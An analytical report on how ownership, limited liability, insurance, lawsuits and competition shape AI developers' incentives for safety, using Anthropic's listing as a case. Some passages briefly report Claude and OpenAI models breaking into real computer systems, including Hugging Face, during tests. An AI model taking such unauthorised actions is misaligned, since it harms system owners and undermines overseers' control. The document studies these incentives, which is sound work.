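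The trustees have no shares, so they lose no money from a delay, which should make it easier for them to favour caution. They also lose no money if they fail to monitor the company closely, whereas a buyout fund loses its own. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's strongest power is to elect directors who would dismiss Amodei. It would then have to persuade Anthropic's staff to stay, which OpenAI's directors failed to do in 2023.

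## Can AI developers leave others to bear the cost of harm?

Under limited liability, an AI developer's shareholders can lose no more than they invested if it harms people, no matter who controls it. If the company does more damage than it can pay for, victims, insurers or taxpayers bear the rest. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because it can't pay the full sum a court might order.

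Debt makes the problem worse. The machine-parts maker from the earlier example is worth $1 billion and owes $700 million. Suppose an explosion at its factory does $1.2 billion of damage. An owner without debt would lose the whole $1 billion, but the buyout fund loses only its $300 million, and the lenders and the injured people divide what is left. A precaution against explosions is therefore worth less than a third as much to the fund as to an owner without debt.

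A business can also split itself into small companies. In Walkovszky v. Carlton, a 1966 New York case, Carlton had spread his taxi fleet over ten companies with two cabs each, and one of the cabs hit a pedestrian. The company that owned the cab carried only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required, and the court did not hold Carlton personally liable.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what this does to behaviour. Someone with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 accident will treat it as a $30,000 accident. In Shavell's model, society wants a firm to choose the amount of care, x, that gives the lowest value of

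x + p(x) × L

L is the harm, and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the firm takes more care. A firm with assets y that neither fears nor seeks risk looks for the lowest value of

x + p(x) × y

A firm whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause takes too little care, and a firm with very few assets takes none. Such firms also have too much reason to enter a dangerous business. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

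### Pollution after a court shielded parent companies

The best test of this theory comes from toxic waste. The American Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites. A clean-up costs $43 million on average and can bankrupt the company responsible, so it matters whether the government can charge the parent company instead. Until 1998 that depended on where the plant was. Federal appeals courts in some regions held a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Courts elsewhere did so only when they could "pierce the corporate veil", which means holding owners liable for a company's debts because they abused its separate legal form, for example to commit fraud.

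The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in United States v. Bestfoods. Since then, a parent has had to pay only if a court pierces the veil or if the parent itself ran the polluting plant. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment. About half the plants in their data were in regions where parents gained new protection, and the rest were where parents already had it. They tracked both groups from 1994 to 2003 using the emissions that plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 6,953 parent companies with about three plants each. They compared plants that had the same parent with each other, and did the same for plants that used the same chemicals.

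Akey and Appel found that plants whose parent companies gained protection put 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. The plants made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to equipment and production processes that reduce pollution, while their production and employment did not rise. Shares of the most exposed parents rose by about 1 percent around the Supreme Court hearing, so investors seem to have understood what the protection was worth.

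The extra pollution came mainly from subsidiaries in weak financial health, and from parents that were close to distress or already had environmental debts. Shavell's theory predicts this, because a parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary can't pay. One weakness is that the plants report their own emissions. But official audits had found the reports fairly accurate, and underreporting would have hidden extra pollution.

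The finding applies only partly to AI developers. All of them have limited liability, but OpenAI and Anthropic are far from insolvent and could pay for ordinary accidents. The ruling's effect on financially weak subsidiaries is therefore little evidence of how the two companies treat such accidents. It is more relevant to harms too large for even them to pay for.

### Buyout funds and the price of polluting

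Owners who care more about profit should react more strongly to the risk of a penalty. Bellon (2022), in *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?*, tested this on 166,279 American oil and gas wells fracked between 2010 and 2021. Fracking means pumping water mixed with chemicals into rock to release the fuel. Companies often drill in several states, so Bellon could compare the same company's wells in the same year under strict and lax enforcement.

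Private equity ownership reduced the use of toxic chemicals by 24.8 percent in states where enforcement was stricter than the median, and by 52.2 percent in states where most voters chose the Democrats, who tend to enforce environmental rules more strictly. Private equity funding had no such effect under contracts in which a fund pays for wells and shares their income but doesn't control the company's managers.

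Funds might buy cleaner companies in stricter states, so Bellon also studied a case where the legal risk fell. In 2015 the federal government adopted a rule that would have restricted fracking on federal and Native American land. A judge blocked it in 2016, and the Trump administration withdrew it in 2017. Companies drilling there then had little reason to expect new rules until California and environmental groups challenged the withdrawal in 2018. During that period, private equity-backed companies used about 40 percent more toxic chemicals on this land than on land where the risk had not changed.

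These percentages come from a draft. The published *Does Private Equity Ownership Make Firms Cleaner?* limits the result to companies that were already private before the buyout and mentions only federal land, so its figures may differ. The experiment also concerned the chance of new regulation, so it shows how funds respond to legal risk in general, not specifically to the risk of a lawsuit.

Bellon thinks the same mechanism explains why buyouts seem to help some people and hurt others. An injured worker has a clear claim against the employer, so a profit-seeking owner has reason to prevent injuries. Nursing-home residents find it harder to hold anyone to account. The earlier finding on greenhouse gases fits too, since companies can emit them almost for free. If Bellon is right, investors who press an AI developer for profit could make it safer where it has to pay for harm and more dangerous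 where others bear the cost.

### How much a $5 trillion harm matters to a company

Suppose an AI developer could spend $3 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent. The precaution prevents $5 billion of harm on average, so it is worthwhile for society. The developer's owners benefit less, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. The table also shows a $300 million precaution that lowers the chance of a $500 billion harm by the same amount. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the company has to pay for as much of the harm as it can afford.

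| Who decides? | Value of preventing the $5 trillion harm (cost $3 billion) | Value of preventing the $500 billion harm (cost $300 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $5 billion: worth it | $500 million: worth it |
| Owners of a company worth $1.5 trillion | $1.5 billion: not worth it | $500 million: worth it |
| Owners of a subsidiary worth $10 billion | $10 million: not worth it | $10 million: not worth it |

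The highly valued developer has 150 times as much to lose as the thin subsidiary, and its owners' incentives match society's for the smaller harm. For the larger harm, the company would have to be worth $3 trillion before its owners gained from taking the precaution. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the journalist Andrew Moran, and OpenAI's November valuation was lower still. Such owners also gain nothing from reducing a harm from $5 trillion to $2 trillion if either would bankrupt the company.

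The incentive weakens as the share price falls. If Anthropic lost three quarters of its value, the same precaution would be worth $500 million to its shareholders. A slump would therefore make liability a weaker deterrent at the same time as fixed payments for computing made it harder to turn down revenue.

The result also depends on the table's assumption of strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the courts would require the $3 billion precaution. A company worth $1.5 trillion that skips it faces a 0.3 percent chance of losing everything, which costs it $4.5 billion on average. If it takes the precaution, it owes nothing even if the disaster happens. It would therefore pay the $3 billion, and so would any company worth more than $1 trillion.

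This is why Shavell thinks the judgment-proof problem affects negligence rules less. But under a negligence rule, the remaining 0.2 percent chance of harm still costs other people $10 billion on average, and the company has no financial reason to count that when it decides whether to build the system at all. Courts would also have to know which precautions to require, which is hard when even METR couldn't measure what GPT-5.6 Sol was able to do.

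Victims would get much less than the owners lost, because most of a developer's value comes from expected future profits, which the disaster would destroy. Suppose a bankrupt developer has $200 billion left, its suppliers claim $400 billion for broken contracts, and its victims claim $5 trillion. If they share the money in proportion to their claims, the victims receive about $185 billion, or less than 4 cents for each dollar of harm.

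### Other things that owners and founders could lose

A company can lose customers, staff and investors long before a court orders it to pay anything. An accident that does $20 billion of damage could reduce a developer's value by $200 billion if customers no longer trust it, so reputation can give a company more reason to prevent moderate harms than liability does. But lawsuits and lost customers together can't cost the owners more than the company is worth.

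AI developers also partly share a reputation. Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident at any developer could turn the public and regulators against the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless developer can therefore pass part of the damage from its mistakes on to more careful rivals.

The founders may care about much more than the value of their shares. They and their families would be exposed to any disaster they caused. Limited liability doesn't protect them from prison either, and Shavell suggests criminal penalties for people who have too little money at stake. No formula can measure how strong these motives are, and competition with less careful rivals can weaken them.

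Investors who own shares in many companies have a financial reason to want more caution. Suppose 40 percent of the $5 trillion harm fell on other listed companies. Investors who each owned a slice of the whole stock market would together count that $2 trillion as well as the developer's own $1.5 trillion, so the precaution would be worth $3.5 billion to them, more than it costs. Pension and index funds come close to this position, but they can't outvote the founders at Anthropic. They would also share in any gains that faster AI brought to their other companies, which might make them want faster development.

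None of these incentives works for a disaster that leaves nobody alive to sue. Mowshowitz remarks that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if the company's AI killed everyone.

### What Anthropic told investors about lawsuits and insurance

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customers and users might sue over what its AI agents do, and that the limits on liability in its contracts might not hold up or be high enough, according to Wang and Godoy's Reuters report, *Anthropic affirme que les agents d'IA incontrôlés représentent un risque juridique incertain*. Anthropic also told investors that it is unsettled whether courts will treat an agent's actions as a product or a service, whether they will apply strict liability or negligence, and when an agent can legally bind its user. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has rejected the idea of agents that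 escape all control and suggested that responsibility for harm lies with the developers or users who instruct them.

Shavell shows why a company that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to buy full insurance. Seven tenths of the premium for full cover would go to losses that the person with $30,000 would never have to bear. The proportions are the same for a developer worth $1.5 trillion that might do $5 trillion of harm. At a 0.2 percent chance of disaster, a fair premium for full cover would be $10 billion, and $7 billion of that would protect only the victims.

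CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that insurers, perhaps even the industry as a whole, might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Anthropic called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving", according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, and said it might have to bear large losses itself.

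OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the *Financial Times*. That would pay for 0.006 percent of a $5 trillion harm. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its investors' money for lawsuits, and Anthropic was already using its own funds to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement. Setting money aside may reassure claimants, but it doesn't increase the total amount the company could pay.

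Insurers are also limiting what they cover for businesses that use AI. By the middle of 2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in ordinary business liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, though few policies contained one yet. Some new AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems whose workings the customer can't explain. These terms could exclude many of the agents that cause concern. If a firm's insurer won't pay for harm caused by its AI agent, the injured person has more reason to seek compensation from the developer.

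Governments could require liability insurance, as most American states do for drivers. Shavell found that this leads to the right amount of care only if insurers can see how careful a customer is and charge accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured company has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, which might lose its own assets. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because it feared that insurance would make people less careful. An insurer can check whether an AI developer had outside experts test a model, but would struggle to judge whether the tests were good enough.

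The alternative to compulsory insurance is to require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that either requirement can shut out firms that have few assets but ought to be in the business. In frontier AI, an asset requirement would favour Alphabet and Meta over new companies, even careful ones.

### Pending lawsuits

Most of the cases over deaths and injuries involve OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists several, including one brought by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, and one brought by the widow of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death and blames his misuse of ChatGPT.

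A California court has joined a lawsuit over the death of Suzanne Adams with a dozen product liability and consumer cases against OpenAI. Adams's son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a second suit, on behalf of Soelberg's estate, to proceed, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge ruled that the two cases were different enough to run at the same time, but did not decide whether OpenAI was to blame. The defendants include Sam Altman personally, so limited liability doesn't stop people from suing a company's managers over their own conduct.

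OpenAI could pay claims of this kind. If it lost a thousand of them at $10 million each, it would owe $10 billion, less than 1 percent of its value in November. The families have difficulty proving that a chatbot caused a death to which other people and illnesses also contributed. A company that expects to win most such cases has less reason to prevent the harm, even though it could easily pay.

Other plaintiffs want courts to restrict AI development, not just award damages. In November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco to block the development of more advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the companies' own warnings and recent break-ins by AI agents, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida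 has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight states that sued in October want to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they share human values.

The judgment-proof problem doesn't weaken an order like this, because a company worth $10 billion has to obey it just as one worth $1.5 trillion does. The plaintiffs still have to persuade a judge to halt an industry over harm that mostly hasn't happened. The nonprofits say they themselves were harmed because they had to divert money from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

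### New rules in Europe and proposals in American states

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to new products from 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order companies to hand over evidence, and can presume a defect where a product is too complex for the victim to prove one. Companies can't use their contracts to escape these claims. The directive also removes countries' option to cap a company's total liability for injuries from identical products, which the old directive allowed at €70 million or more.

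The directive still leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged private property or lost personal data. A company like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into, would have to rely on other laws. A developer can usually escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, which may often be the case for defects in new models. Models already on sale stay under the older rules unless the developer substantially changes them. The directive removes the legal cap on liability but doesn't require developers to hold assets or insurance, so the size of the company still limits what victims can collect.

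American states have considered both increasing and reducing AI developers' liability. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophes and let the state's attorney general sue them, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In 2025, a Rhode Island bill proposed something closer to strict liability for injuries to people other than the model's user, and another California bill, SB 813, offered developers a defence against injury claims if an approved private body had certified their model. Neither passed that year. California did pass a law, in force since January 2026, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own.

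A certification defence works like a negligence rule in which the certifier decides how much care is enough. In the $5 trillion example, it could lead a developer worth $1.5 trillion to spend the $3 billion if the certifier demanded it. If the certifier were lax, the developer would spend nothing and still owe no damages.

### Could Amazon, Google or Microsoft have to pay?

Shavell's remaining remedy is to make a richer party share the liability. Suppose a court could also collect from a partner worth $2 trillion. The developer and its partner would together have $3.5 trillion to lose, and the precaution that costs $3 billion would be worth $3.5 billion to them. How much of the liability a court could place on the partner depends on what the partner did.

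| The partner's role | Example | What the partner could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic | The value of the shares |
| Lender | Amazon holds Anthropic's convertible notes | The money it lent |
| Parent company | Alphabet owns Google DeepMind | More than its investment, if it ran the harmful activity itself or a court pierced the veil |
| Seller | Amazon and Google sell Claude to their cloud customers | Possibly damages, if courts treat Claude as a defective product |

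The Bestfoods ruling suggests that merely being a shareholder carries little risk of liability for a company's harms. It concerned one pollution law but followed the ordinary principles of company law. A parent could appoint a subsidiary's directors, approve its budgets and supervise its finances without becoming liable for its pollution. Amazon and Google can do less than that at Anthropic because their shares are nonvoting.

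Partners are more exposed to liability as sellers. The EU's new directive treats a company that puts its own name on a product as the manufacturer, so Microsoft would be liable for a defective Copilot even if the fault lay in a model that OpenAI had built. Lawyers also have an obvious reason to add a rich partner as a defendant, though making it pay is much harder than naming it in a lawsuit. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reports that a proposed class action in 2023 over OpenAI's use of personal data also named Microsoft.

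Legislators could change this, and there is some evidence that doing so would affect behaviour. A 1996 law reduced American lenders' exposure to the clean-up costs of some of their borrowers. Those borrowers then polluted more and cut their investment in pollution control by 14.7 percent, according to Bellon's *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*. A 2008 court decision made it harder for bankrupt companies to escape certain clean-up costs, which left less for their creditors. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that companies that were close to bankruptcy and released the relevant chemicals then polluted less.

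Those lenders had no seats on the board, but they could charge more or refuse to lend. Amazon and Google could likewise withhold money or computing capacity, as far as their long contracts with Anthropic allow. A partner that had to pay for Anthropic's accidents would probably demand votes, or at least the right to inspect its safety tests, before investing again.

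## What does the record of AI developers show, before and after listing?

The public record of how careful AI developers are is thin, because outsiders can rarely inspect their safety tests. It covers a handful of companies, which supply most of the information themselves, and hardly anyone has measured the harm they do. By 5 December 2026, Anthropic had been listed for only 16 days. Researchers can still use the record to test some simple explanations, such as the idea that private developers take more care than listed ones.

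### Grades by type of owner

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks, which are published rules on when a model is too dangerous to train or release without extra protection. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

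No company scored above a C+ in the 2026 AI Safety Index. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The index uses evidence collected up to 3 June, before either SpaceX or Anthropic listed.

| Developer | Owner on 3 June 2026 | Rank | Safety framework | Governance | Answered the institute's survey? |
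|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private | 1 | B- | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | Private | 2 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed company | 3 | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | Listed | 4 | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | Listed in Hong Kong | 5 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a listed company | 6 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, then still private | 7 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | Private | 8 | F | F | No |
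| Mistral | Private | 9 | F | F | No |

Private developers took the top two places and the bottom three, with the listed ones in between. The average rank was 4.5 for listed developers and 5.4 for private ones, but nine companies are too few for the difference to be meaningful. Some ranks also changed without a change of control. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth under the same controlling shareholder, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh with Elon Musk in charge throughout.

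According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the four lowest-ranked companies are the four that did not answer the survey. Their grades partly reflect that they didn't respond, although a company that won't answer questions about safety may also do less about it. Mistral complained that the framework doesn't suit developers whose models anyone can download.

The grades depend mostly on what developers promise, test and publish, and provide little information about safety outcomes. Anthropic came first, yet a few weeks later it reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI came second, and its models broke into Hugging Face that summer. DeepSeek and Mistral have not reported anything similar. Their models may be less capable and so have caused no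 such incidents, or the companies may not have looked. A low count in an injury log is ambiguous in the same way, but American employers have to keep a log and inspectors check it.

### How much computing goes to safety

Spending on safety would show a developer's priorities better than a grade does, but developers rarely disclose it. In September, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

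News reports differ on what another figure in the same post, 12 percent, measures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes it as safety's share of the computing used for AI-led research, while EconoTimes describes it as AI-led research's share of all research computing. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range of 6 to 12 percent for safety, depending on the type of research.

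The 6 percent figure covers only one week, and Anthropic chose which projects to count as safety. The company calls its estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power.

Anthropic spent about $9.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If two thirds of that went to research and training, as in the first half of the year, the 6 percent share comes to roughly $390 million, or 2.3 percent of the quarter's revenue. That is about five times the quarterly cost of the 300 safety researchers in the earlier example. A company under pressure could therefore free computing worth far more by shrinking safety experiments than it would save by dismissing the people who run them, and outsiders would be less likely to notice.

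In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team that would study how to control AI much smarter than people. That share is not comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent because it applied to a fixed amount of computing. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, for example, the team would get an average of 5 units a year. If OpenAI used 2,000 units in 2026, those 5 units would be 0.25 percent of that year's total.

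The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike said the team had at times struggled to get computing power, and *Fortune* reported that it never received the promised share. OpenAI was private and a charity's board controlled it, so pressure over quarterly earnings can't have caused this, the best-known broken promise on safety spending. Investment in ChatGPT may have contributed, because the products it funded needed the same chips.

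### Did weaker promises follow money or rivals?

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approach a danger limit.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain levels of ability until it had strong enough protections, as TIME's *Inside Anthropic* explains. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to slow down or stop regardless of what others did. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors pressed ahead.

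Anthropic had raised $30 billion 12 days before the change, and its rivals had also released new models that month. The timing of OpenAI's revision is just as ambiguous. On 15 April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without similar protections. It had announced a $40 billion funding round two weeks earlier, and it released o3 the day after the revision.

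Google DeepMind and Meta provide a better test of whether funding events lead developers to weaken their safety promises, because neither company holds funding rounds. Both weakened their promises too, which competition can explain but funding events can't. Some of the new promises also depend explicitly on what competitors do, but this is weaker evidence that competition was the cause, because a company would rather blame its rivals than its investors.

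*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, suggests that money shapes what Anthropic says in public. Each of the company's 2026 warnings about AI that it lists came close to a product launch or a financing event, but the post acknowledges that it can't prove anyone planned this. The pattern is less striking than it looks. Between June and November, Anthropic filed for its listing twice, began trading, and released models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November. About 56 percent of the days in those six months fell within 11 days of one of these six events, so a warning on a random date would more often than not have looked suspicious.

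In one case, Anthropic slowed down while it was raising money. In February 2025, staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then nearly ready to launch, might help someone make a biological weapon. He was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion, but he ordered more tests. They took almost a week and showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relies on Bloomberg. The short delay probably didn't put the round at risk, so this case shows only that raising money doesn't always make managers hurry.

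### A race with no investors in it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) uses a model to show how competition alone can make developers careless. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

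A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. In equilibrium, the leader's safety is

s = Δ / e, or 1 if that is smaller

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.4. If it chose 0.6, the other team could win by setting its own safety just below 0.4. The other team would do so because its payoff would be nearly 0.4, compared with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it let the leader win. The leader's choice of 0.4 is the highest safety level at which the other team gains nothing by overtaking. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

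| Leader's advantage | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

Races are more dangerous when they are close, and adding teams makes them closer. If capabilities are spread evenly at random over a range, the average gap between the best team and the next best is a third of that range with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risk when they know more about each other's capabilities. That is a reason against having developers publish measures of their progress, as Anthropic wants them to, although publishing how well a company supervises its AI agents wouldn't show rivals how far behind they are.

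Developers in the model cut corners even though it has no investors, debt or stock market. But finance could affect e, which measures how bad it is for a developer when a rival wins. OpenAI expects to need large sums of new money until 2030, and falling behind would make them harder to raise, so losing would hurt it more than it would hurt a company with secure funding. Amazon owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it should care less which of them wins, but it can't set either company's safety level.

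The real race also differs from the model, in which only one team wins and each chooses its precautions once. AI developers release models every few weeks and can sell safety to cautious customers, so the numbers in the table can't predict real risks. The direction of the effect is more believable, and one early episode fits it. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training Claude and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway, as TIME describes.

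### What other companies did after listing

No one has studied how listing affects safety at an AI developer, but economists have studied how it affects research and investment.

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that filed to list on an American exchange and completed the listing with companies that filed and then withdrew. Companies that withdraw may be worse, so Bernstein used the Nasdaq index to account for this. A company is more likely to withdraw if the index falls in the two months after it files, for reasons unrelated to the quality of its research.

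Going public lowered the quality of a company's own research by about 40 percent, measured by how often later patents cited its patents, but the number of patents did not fall. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. Listed companies made up for some of this by hiring new inventors and buying other firms' inventions.

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared American listed companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. The listed companies invested substantially less, and increased their investment less when their opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most strongly to earnings news, which suggests managers limited investment to protect their quarterly profits. But closely held private firms differ from listed ones in many ways that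 matching by size and industry can't remove.

Both findings suggest that a listed developer might neglect safety research, which costs money now and pays off later, if at all. They also suggest that it might neglect other long-term research, including research that produces dangerous models. A listing could therefore slow both safety and capability research, and neither study shows which would slow more.

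Bernstein's finding about inventors may be the more useful one for Anthropic. Staff who hold shares can leave more freely once they can sell them, and as many as 303 million restricted shares and other securities could become eligible for sale on 15 December, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). Departures of safety researchers would be easier to count than most of what happens inside the company.

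### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, 11 days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. He said Anthropic wanted to improve its alignment work and better protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay and promised to extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

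Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a training delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. The delay came before the listing, so listing didn't cause it. OpenAI, still private, had paused some of its training earlier in the year.

Outsiders can't check the dates because, according to Tech Trenches, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining begins. Tech Trenches still believes that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Smaller-scale research continues meanwhile. Amodei also said that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models to work such as security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others were moving, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a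 "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The shift involves perhaps 3 percent of Anthropic's staff. Moving staff is a bigger commitment than making a promise, but these figures also come from the company.

Anthropic says it has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. That number measures effort, since a thief needs only one that remains.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. The delay probably contributed little to the rise. Index funds had to buy the shares because MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was about to add the company, and the price had already risen about 11 percent the previous Friday. The price had fallen as low as $73.85 five days before the announcement, and it reached $121.04 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).

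A reaction to the delay itself would have been too small to see among such swings. At the earlier estimate of $130 million a week, holding back a new model for six weeks costs about $800 million. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.9 trillion at that day's closing price, so the shares should have fallen by about 4 cents. Investors also knew about most of the delay beforehand from the prospectus. Losing the lead to a rival would cost far more, but it's impossible to tell from the price whether investors worried about that.

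Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, which suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who works there, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is putting off one training run while the rest of its research continues. Anthropic could therefore lose customers while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives.

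Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment, and it decides for itself which research counts as making models more capable.

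Neither estimate covers Amodei's stated purpose for the delay, which was to gain time for security and alignment work. Once outside testers examine the finished model, it should become clearer whether Anthropic used the time well.

Anthropic seems to have accepted a longer delay when it was private. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei says the company held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Part of that delay wasn't voluntary, because NDTV reports that the American government barred Anthropic from releasing the model to foreigners from 12 June until the end of the month. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that many of Anthropic's safety decisions were expensive but thinks the company had little choice in several cases. Holding back a finished model also differs from delaying pretraining, so the two episodes don't show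 that listing made Anthropic less willing to accept delays.

### A comparison that could settle more

Anthropic's listing allows a before-and-after test, with OpenAI as the comparison. OpenAI resembles the companies in Bernstein's study that filed to go public and then stayed private, though the match is imperfect because OpenAI chose to wait, partly for safety, according to Altman.

Anthropic may have changed its behaviour while preparing to list. The "before" period should therefore end on 1 June 2026, when the company submitted its draft registration. The "after" period should run from 19 November until OpenAI lists. Researchers would need to choose their measures now, before they know the results.

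| Measure | If pressure from shareholders matters most | If scrutiny of listed companies matters most | If competition matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of research computing, in weeks chosen at random | Falls at Anthropic relative to OpenAI | Rises at Anthropic relative to OpenAI | Moves together at both |
| Harmful actions by AI agents, per million decisions | Rise at Anthropic relative to OpenAI | Fall at Anthropic relative to OpenAI | Move together at both |
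| Release dates | Anthropic's cluster just before a quarter ends | No clusters at quarter ends | Both companies' follow rivals' launches |
| Changes to published safety promises | Anthropic weakens more of them | Anthropic weakens fewer of them | Each weakens its promises after the other does |
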